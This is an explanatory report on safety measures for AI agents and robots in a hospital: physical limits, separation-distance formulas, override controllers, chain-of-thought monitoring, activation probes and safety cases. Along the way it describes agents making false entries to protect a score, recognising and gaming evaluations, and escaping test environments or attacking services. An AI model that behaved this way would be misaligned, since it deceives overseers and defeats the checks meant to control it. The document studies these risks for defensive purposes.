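The simplest limits are mechanical. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* describes physical stops on a robot's joints, which restrict the space it can reach even if something else fails. The hospital could fit such stops to the two-armed robot so that its arms can't reach the nearest bed. But the robot then couldn't pass anything to a patient, and the stops wouldn't protect anyone who walked up to the shelf.

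ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, allows several ways of working. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person while moving, as long as the contact is too weak to injure. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how this becomes a limit on speed. The limit depends on the largest force a part of the body can take (F), its stiffness (k), and the effective masses of the robot (m_r) and the body part (m_h):

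v_max = F / √(k × m), where m = (m_r × m_h) / (m_r + m_h)

With invented values of 150 newtons for the maximum force, 25,000 newtons per metre for the stiffness, 5 kg for the arm and 40 kg for the body part, the speed limit is 0.45 metres per second. If the arm picks up a 10 kg crate, the limit falls to about 0.29. The robot must slow down when it carries something heavy, and if it has the wrong weight, the limit will be wrong too. The formula covers only the impact, so a robot that obeys the limit can still injure someone by touching them gently with a needle or a hot cup.

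A robot also needs a way for people to stop it. *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* lists an immediate stop among the specification's requirements, along with limits on joint speed and torque. An emergency button is cheap, but someone has to be close enough to press it and react in time. Stopping can also be unsafe. An arm that freezes while pressing a person's hand against a shelf keeps pressing, and an arm that loses power may drop what it is carrying.

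### A controller that can overrule the model

A faster safeguard is a second, much simpler controller that takes over when the robot gets close to a safety boundary. Engineers can check this controller thoroughly because it deals only with positions, speeds and braking. *Water the plant* and *put away the saline* are the same to it. One version repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The learned model proposes the next short movement, such as moving the arm 10 centimetres towards the shelf.
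2. The simple controller works out how the robot would brake to a stop after that movement.
3. It calculates all the space the arm could pass through while moving and braking, and all the space that anyone nearby could reach in the same time.
4. If the two spaces don't overlap, it lets the movement go ahead and saves the braking plan.
5. If they do overlap, it rejects the movement and carries out the braking plan it saved in the previous round, which it has already checked.
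6. It gives control back to the model once the person has moved far enough away.

The robot therefore never starts a movement without a checked way to stop. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that calculating the reachable space in this way can let a robot keep working about 0.2 metres from a person, if sensors track the person continuously.

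A controller can slow a robot without stopping it. In *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019), a robot arm moved at up to 1 metre per second when nobody was near, slowed to 0.42 metres per second when a person came close, and stopped only when the person's head came too close. The controller applied a stricter limit immediately, but relaxed it only after a filter confirmed that the person had left.

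This kind of override depends on knowing where people are. Svarny and colleagues used a neural network to find people in camera images, and noted that their system was not safety-rated. It ignored the lower body, and they set it up to minimise the chance of anything blocking the camera's view. On a ward, a curtain could hide a patient completely. Even a simple, thoroughly checked controller can still rely on a learned model to detect whether the space is empty.

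Industrial sensors such as light curtains, which detect anything that crosses a beam, avoid this dependence but can't tell a person from a trolley. A robot arm that relies on them therefore has to slow down or stop for an automated vehicle as it would for a person (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021, *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*). In the hospital, the two-armed robot would stop each time the delivery robot brought it a crate.

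### How much distance a robot needs

The boundary that triggers a stop has a precise definition. In the part of ISO/TS 15066 that deals with speed and separation, the robot must stop before a person can reach it while it is moving. The protective separation distance, as Himmelsbach and colleagues give it, is:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C is how far part of a body can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

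If the system doesn't measure a person's speed, it assumes 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. If it brakes evenly, its average speed while braking is 0.5 metres per second, so:

S_h = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m

S_r = 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m

S_s = 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 m

The total is 0.89 metres before adding the three sensor margins. The person's movement accounts for most of it, so a robot that takes longer to react needs far more room even at a modest speed. The next table changes only the reaction time. Its second and third rows use the times for a robot guardrail model and a language-model monitor from the earlier comparison of safety checks.

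| Reaction time | Person's movement | Robot before braking | Robot while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s, simple controller | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.89 m |
| 0.54 s, smaller EMBGuard | 1.34 m | 0.54 m | 0.15 m | 2.03 m |
| 2 s, language-model monitor | 3.68 m | 2.00 m | 0.15 m | 5.83 m |

A robot that relied on a language model to stop it would have to stay nearly 6 metres away from anyone who might walk towards it, so it could not be used in most hospital rooms.

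The formula's result is only as accurate as the measurements put into it. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) applies it to a commercial arm and gets 0.236 metres, leaving out the margins for the sensor that detects people. But the example assumes that the arm, moving at 5 metres per second, stops in 0.1 seconds and travels only 5 centimetres while stopping. If it braked at a steady rate, it would travel 25 centimetres in that time, and the total would be about 0.44 metres.

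Limits should also be based on the worst-case reaction time, not the average. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) write that safety standards require this. They found that their system was slowest when something happened just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice. At distances below 0.5 metres, they also assume that people move faster, at 2 metres per second.

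Large safety margins make robots slow. According to Bricher and Müller, companies often run a robot at the lowest speed that any part of its workspace requires, even where it could safely move faster. Their system instead adjusted the speed to the nearest part of a person's body and completed a task up to 15% faster than conventional safety equipment allowed. However, it is not certified for real use. A hospital would probably need wider margins than a factory, because patients may be frail or fall towards the robot.

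### Whether limits make readable reasoning unnecessary

For hazards that someone can specify in advance, a hospital mostly does not need to know what the agent is thinking, because the limits work regardless. Once a nurse's scan closes each delivery, for example, it no longer matters whether the agent wants to make a false entry. Anthropic's account of its automated check lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: too much initiative, an honest mistake, hijacking by planted instructions and a goal of its own. Blocking the action is the defence in all four cases.

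Limits don't test the purpose of the actions they permit. The supply agent can serve the nearest wards first to improve its score, or favour one supplier in every close decision, without breaking any rule in the table. The delivery robot can park in front of a fire exit without breaking a limit on speed or force, because it isn't moving. The two-armed robot can keep its distance from everyone while it puts the wrong fluid on the shelf. Someone who thought of these actions could write a rule against each one, but readable reasoning might reveal actions that nobody has thought of.

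Limits make readable reasoning less valuable. In the earlier example with a wide range of action and the same catch rates, losing it cost £3,000 a day. If limits cut the average loss from each missed action from £100,000 to £10,000 and nothing else changes, that cost falls to £300 a day. However, the remaining harm will tend to come from permitted actions with a bad purpose, which are hard to recognise from the outside, so the gap between the catch rates with and without readable reasoning may widen.

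The security agencies' guidance recommends monitoring agents' internal reasoning as well as limiting their actions, and looking for differences between what agents say they intend and what they do. Anthropic likewise describes blocking actions and monitoring the chain of thought as complementary. Its automated check doesn't see the agent's own explanations, so they can't lead it to approve an action it should block, but it also can't catch a harmless-looking action whose purpose appears only in the reasoning. The check also missed dangerous actions in 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

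Software limits also work only if the agent can't break them. A sandbox is a program, and the best models are now very good at finding flaws in programs. A steel stop on a joint is equally strong however capable the model is, so the hospital can rely on the robot's physical limits for longer than on the agent's digital ones.

These limits also make agents and robots less useful. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. If the hospital followed this advice strictly, it probably wouldn't let an agent manage saline at all. A robot that stops whenever someone is within 0.89 metres can't work beside a nurse, and one that slows down instead takes longer to stock the shelf.

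People tend to remove limits that get in their way. Anthropic reports that 62% of its programming agent's users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A hospital would have stricter rules than these programmers, but its night staff would have the same reason to get around a limit that kept stopping deliveries.

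The guidance recommends starting with tight limits and loosening them gradually as the agent proves reliable. But a year of good orders under a £500 limit is weak evidence of what the agent would do with £50,000, because it has never had the chance to misuse that much. If the hospital could read the agent's reasoning, it might find larger orders the agent considered and dropped only because of the limit.

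## Evidence and rules before deployment

A hospital that wants to raise its supply agent's order limit to £50,000, or let it direct a robot arm beside patients, needs evidence about tasks the agent has never done. Most of that evidence has to come from the developer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) recommends that developers measure monitorability and use the results in decisions about training and deployment.

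If an agent's reasoning is hard to read, the developer can test whether monitors still catch its misconduct, disclose how it built the model, read the model's internal state, or show that the model behaves well.

### Testing monitors on the real job

A monitorability test is most informative when it uses the same agent, tools and monitor as the real job. For the supply agent, the developer could copy the hospital's software and stage 100 runs in which the agent closes a delivery early or splits an order to avoid needing approval. It could mix these with 1,000 honest runs, then count how many staged runs the monitor catches and how many honest runs it wrongly flags. Repeating the test without showing the monitor the chain of thought would show how much the reasoning helps it.

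If the monitor caught 90 of the 100 staged cases, its true catch rate on such cases would probably be between 83% and 94%. That is precise enough to distinguish a monitor that catches 90% from one that catches 60%, but not from one that catches 85%.

A monitor's catch rate in testing can mislead because testers usually have to tell the agent to misbehave, and an agent that misbehaves unprompted may write something quite different. The rate also applies only to the conditions of the test. If the developer's monitor read the full chain of thought but a hospital's monitor gets summaries, the hospital can't rely on the same rate.

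Test results also go out of date. OpenAI first published a chain-of-thought controllability score with GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, the model followed instructions about its reasoning in only 0.3% of 10,000-character chains of thought. Astra, released six months later, had far more control. If a hospital's provider replaced the model, the hospital would need a test of the new one before relying on the old limits.

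For the two-armed robot, the developer would also have to stage bad grips and unsafe paths and count how many the safety system stopped in time.

### Disclosing design and training choices

Customers could judge a test result better if they knew what might have made the model harder to read. Pachocki and his co-authors at OpenAI found that models reason more without writing it down when pretraining makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers expect these trends to make models harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

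A useful disclosure would state how many layers and loops the model has, whether its developer used data written by other models, and whether any automated grader could see the chain of thought during training. It would also cover memory, since Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems may store memories as vectors instead of text. Kahn describes a technique called Prefix Sliding, which keeps the original prompt and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning but discards many of the tokens in between. A hospital using such a system would want to know whether its logs still include the discarded text.

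Disclosure can show how much step-by-step computation is possible between one written token and the next, but not whether the model writes down its real reasons. A true disclosure can also be too vague to help. "We use some looping" could mean 2 loops, which may do little harm, or 40. When Astra came out, Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about its architecture in future, so the first customers had to decide without those details.

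Developers have a fair reason to keep some of this from competitors. They could still give the details in confidence to a regulator or an outside tester, who could then publish a conclusion.

### Reading the model before it acts

An activation probe can produce evidence even when the model writes nothing. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tested probes that look at an agent's internal state just before it decides whether to use a tool. The researchers, who work at the bank Barclays, used two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Their method has five steps:

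1. They cut off the agent's record just before its next step, so the probe can't see what the agent does.
2. They read the model's internal numbers at several layers and average them over the last 32 tokens.
3. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, turns these numbers into a long list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. People can give some of the features names, such as "passwords".
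4. One probe estimates the probability that the step needs a tool.
5. Another probe rates the risk of the next tool call as low, medium or high.

The probe in step 4 multiplies each feature by a weight it learned in training and adds up the results to get a sum, s, which it converts into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 1.7 gives about 85%.

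Tatsat and Shater trained the probes on recorded tasks in which the correct next step was known. They used keywords to label the risk of each tool call. Looking something up usually counted as low risk, creating or changing a record as medium, and logging in, sending messages outside or running dangerous commands as high. The table compares the probes with a rule that gives the same answer every time. The paper reports the probes' accuracy, and the other figures in the table were calculated from its counts.

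| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's accuracy on whether a step needs a tool | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy of always answering "yes" | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Probe's accuracy on the risk of a tool call | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy of always answering "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| High-risk calls that the probe rated as high | 49 of 69 (71%) | 61 of 89 (69%) |

Nearly all the calls were low-risk, so a rule that never raised an alarm would have scored almost as high as 90.3%. The last row is more informative. The probes found about 70% of the high-risk calls and wrongly rated only 2% to 3% of the low-risk ones as high. They could help choose which calls to examine more closely, but a hospital couldn't rely on them alone.

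"High risk" here means a type of action can have serious consequences, not that the agent is doing something wrong. When the supply agent closes the delivery to ward 6 at 2:29, it changes a record, which is a medium-risk action whether the entry is true or false. To detect the lie, a developer would have to train a different probe on examples of deception and show that it also works on deception it wasn't trained on.

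The probe for tool need might be more helpful that night, because an agent that closes a delivery without checking the robot's position has skipped a tool call it needed. In the study, the probe flagged about 75% of the cases where GPT-OSS skipped a needed call.

The researchers also ran the probes on a different set of tasks without retraining them. The tool-need probe was still right 87.7% of the time for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma, but the risk probe transferred less well. They conclude that users would have to reset the thresholds for new tools. For the hospital, that could mean resetting them every time it connects the agent to another supplier.

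A simpler probe that reads the internal numbers directly was more accurate on the original tasks, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the sparse autoencoder because auditors can inspect the features behind a warning. For Gemma, the main risk features were about passwords and logins, which makes sense. For GPT-OSS, they included one labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges", which would not help an auditor much. Removing the ten most important features changed the tool-need probe's answer in 4 of 10 cases for GPT-OSS, which shows what the probe depends on but not what makes the agent act.

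The study's method is not yet ready for production use. The study covers two open models, a few of their layers and one rough scheme for labelling risk. Simpler uses of probes are already in production. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was using activation classifiers to check every token its monitored models produced. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the work. The whole monitoring system added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models. These details show that a large developer can run probes as a first filter, but they don't show how much the probes catch.

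The same method could in principle work on a vision-language-action model, which also has layers that a probe can read before each movement. A probe only computes a weighted sum, so it could probably keep up with a robot that makes five movements a second. The developer would need thousands of labelled examples, such as moments just before an arm hit something or dropped a bag. If the robot never noticed the patient's drip line, its internal state would contain no warning for a probe to find. A hospital also can't infer from the accuracy figures for tool calls how well a probe would work on an arm.

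### Good behaviour in tests

A developer can also argue that the agent's reasons matter less because it behaves well, but this argument is weaker if the agent recognises tests and changes its behaviour during them. Taylor and colleagues call this evaluation gaming and report that it already threatens the validity of some audits of whether models are aligned.

Suppose the supply agent completes 300 test runs without misconduct. If it never recognises a test, the usual 95% confidence limit allows a true rate of misconduct of up to about 1% of runs. If it recognises a share r of the tests, and those runs reveal nothing about how it behaves at other times, the limit for n clean runs becomes:

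highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − r))

If the agent recognises half the tests, the limit doubles to 2%. If it recognises 90% of them, only 30 runs still count, and the limit is 10%.

Testers mostly estimate r from what the model writes, so unreadable reasoning also weakens the evidence from behavioural tests. A developer therefore can't replace readable reasoning with good test behaviour alone. It also needs a way to measure recognition that doesn't depend on the text, perhaps a probe.

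Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognize a test by replaying real work instead of inventing scenarios. For example, they could give the supply agent last winter's orders with one supplier's prices changed. Longer tests would also help. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. An agent that gains permissions over several months may need tests that span many shifts.

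### A safety case for the supply agent

No single kind of evidence is enough, so someone has to combine several kinds into an argument, which engineers call a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A case for an agent that orders saline therefore doesn't cover the same agent when it moves a robot arm.

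*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal didn't cover companies that build products on those models, such as a firm that adapts one to run hospital robots.

OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge with each generation of models, which makes it hard to argue for safety as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

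The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main proposals. Developers should track how often models recognise tests and set levels that block further progress. Automated graders should not see the chain of thought. Developers should keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter and use a live monitor that can pause a run automatically. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi writes that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have to approve a run, and staff would record their dissents.

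Thezvi thinks the list would be a great improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that a list of risks covers only those someone thought of. He also wants prevented attempts at misconduct to count as incidents. That rule would be harder to apply to an agent whose intentions nobody can read.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and then to customers. Each review considers whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The hospital would need the same kind of review for its own tools.

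Its safety case might start with the claim that the supply agent is safe enough to order supplies and direct the delivery robot at night. The table breaks this claim into smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | If the reasoning is unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't exceed its spending limit or send the robot outside its area | Attempts to break the limits | Still holds |
| Staff can stop the agent and get saline to the wards without it | Night-time drills | Still holds |
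| The agent rarely misuses its permissions | Behavioural tests | Weaker, because testers know less about how often it recognised a test |
| Monitors catch at least 85% of misuse in time | A monitorability test with the hospital's tools | Fails if monitors can't reach 85% without the reasoning |
| Investigators can find the cause of an incident | Position records, protected logs and the chain of thought | Weaker, because they can establish what happened but often not why |

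In the earlier invented example, the catch rate was 90% with readable reasoning and 60% without it, so the claim about monitors would hold only for the agent whose reasoning can be read.

The hospital could still repair the argument by replacing the claim about monitors with a stronger claim about limits. With the narrow range of action in that example, the expected loss rose from £10 to £40 a day. It would return to £10 if the hospital tightened the agent's permissions until the average loss from a missed action fell from £10,000 to £2,500. But the calculation assumes that one action in 100,000 is harmful, and the evidence for that figure comes from behavioural tests, which are weaker when the reasoning is unreadable.

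### What the law requires

Laws on AI models and laws on machines developed separately, and a hospital robot run by a language-model agent may fall under both.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents |
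| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In application since 2 August 2025 | Developers document the model's architecture and main design choices, and reduce systemic risks from the most capable models |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Risk management, logs and human oversight |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 | Safe design, with an outside assessment for some safety functions that use machine learning |
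| ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 | Published, and voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | Safe design and use of industrial robots, including those that work near people |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates. For humanoid robots, an ISO group has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that must keep their balance. An ordinary emergency stop can be dangerous with these robots, because a robot that loses power may fall on someone.

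Some of these duties could give regulators a way to ask about readable reasoning. Under the AI Act, the authorities can request a model's technical documentation, which could reveal loops that the developer hasn't made public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers some risks from models the company uses internally, namely those from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A model that learned to keep a plan out of its monitored text would be an obvious example.

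OpenAI's safety cases are still the company's own practice. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results in system cards, and that governments prepare ways to verify those results in case they later want national or international rules. Perlo and colleagues favour certifying robots before public use, but this is also only a proposal.

### Accountability and calls for a standard

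*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't make AI more capable at the expense of scrutiny. It opens with the incidents of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several firms.

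An agent's reasoning can matter to accountability, as in the hospital example. If the supply agent's false entry leaves a patient without saline, the hospital may want to know whether the agent misread the robot's status, followed a planted instruction or protected its score. A misreading might be the fault of the robot's maker, while a planted instruction might be the fault of whoever secured the system. If the agent was protecting its score, the fault might lie with the developer or with the hospital's own scoring. Without readable reasoning, each party could plausibly blame the others. A law could still assign responsibility in advance, as Britain's does for self-driving cars, so that victims get compensation without anyone having to prove why the agent acted as it did. Investigators would still need to know the cause to prevent another incident.

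Several people and companies want a common standard. Daniel Kokotajlo told Pachocki that political will wouldn't be enough and that the industry needed "thoughtful technical specifications". Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI has also called for international standards with shared definitions of good evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. A standards body run by its largest members might set a standard they already meet, so it would matter who else had a vote.

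### Whether a threshold would work

A monitorability threshold would bar a model from certain tools or machines unless monitors caught a minimum share of its misconduct in staged tests. A developer that knows the tests could game the threshold by training its model to reveal its misconduct in exactly those situations. Keeping graders away from the chain of thought removes the most direct way to do this, and outside testers could use secret cases and replace them often. According to Business Standard, much of the testing currently stays inside the companies.

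Even an honest developer will change a model that fails and test it again, and after enough attempts may find a version that passes without being easier to monitor in real use. Korbak lists this kind of indirect pressure among the threats to readable reasoning. Regulators could reduce it by requiring companies to report every failed attempt, but any test a model must pass before release will have this problem to some degree.

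A threshold that scores the text itself could also favour systems that only sound transparent. A robot that describes each movement in fluent sentences might pass, while a simple controller that writes nothing and can't push hard enough to hurt anyone might fail. A better rule would score what monitors catch when they can read the text and compare that with what they catch from actions alone. Misleading text would then lower the system's score, as it would have in AISI's simulation, where the monitor caught fewer violations when it could read the reasoning. The simple controller could qualify through evidence of its physical limits.

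Delaney and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep its models monitorable, compared with what society gains. They expect companies to fear that a competitor will drop readable reasoning and undercut them. Kahn cites studies in which looped models needed 50% to 90% less computing power than ordinary models for the same work, which suggests that the tax could be large. However, those savings may not carry over to the leading models, and a model with only a few loops may keep much of the saving while staying readable.

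Suppose a looped model costs the hospital £20 a day to run and an ordinary one costs £40 to £200, so that readable reasoning costs an extra £20 to £180. In the earlier example, unreadable reasoning cost the hospital £30 a day when the agent had a narrow range of action and £3,000 when it had a wide one. The readable model is therefore worth buying for the narrow job only if the extra cost is below £30 a day, but for the wide job it is worth buying even at £180. These figures are invented, but they support a threshold that rises with an agent's permissions and the harm its machines can do, rather than a single threshold for every model.
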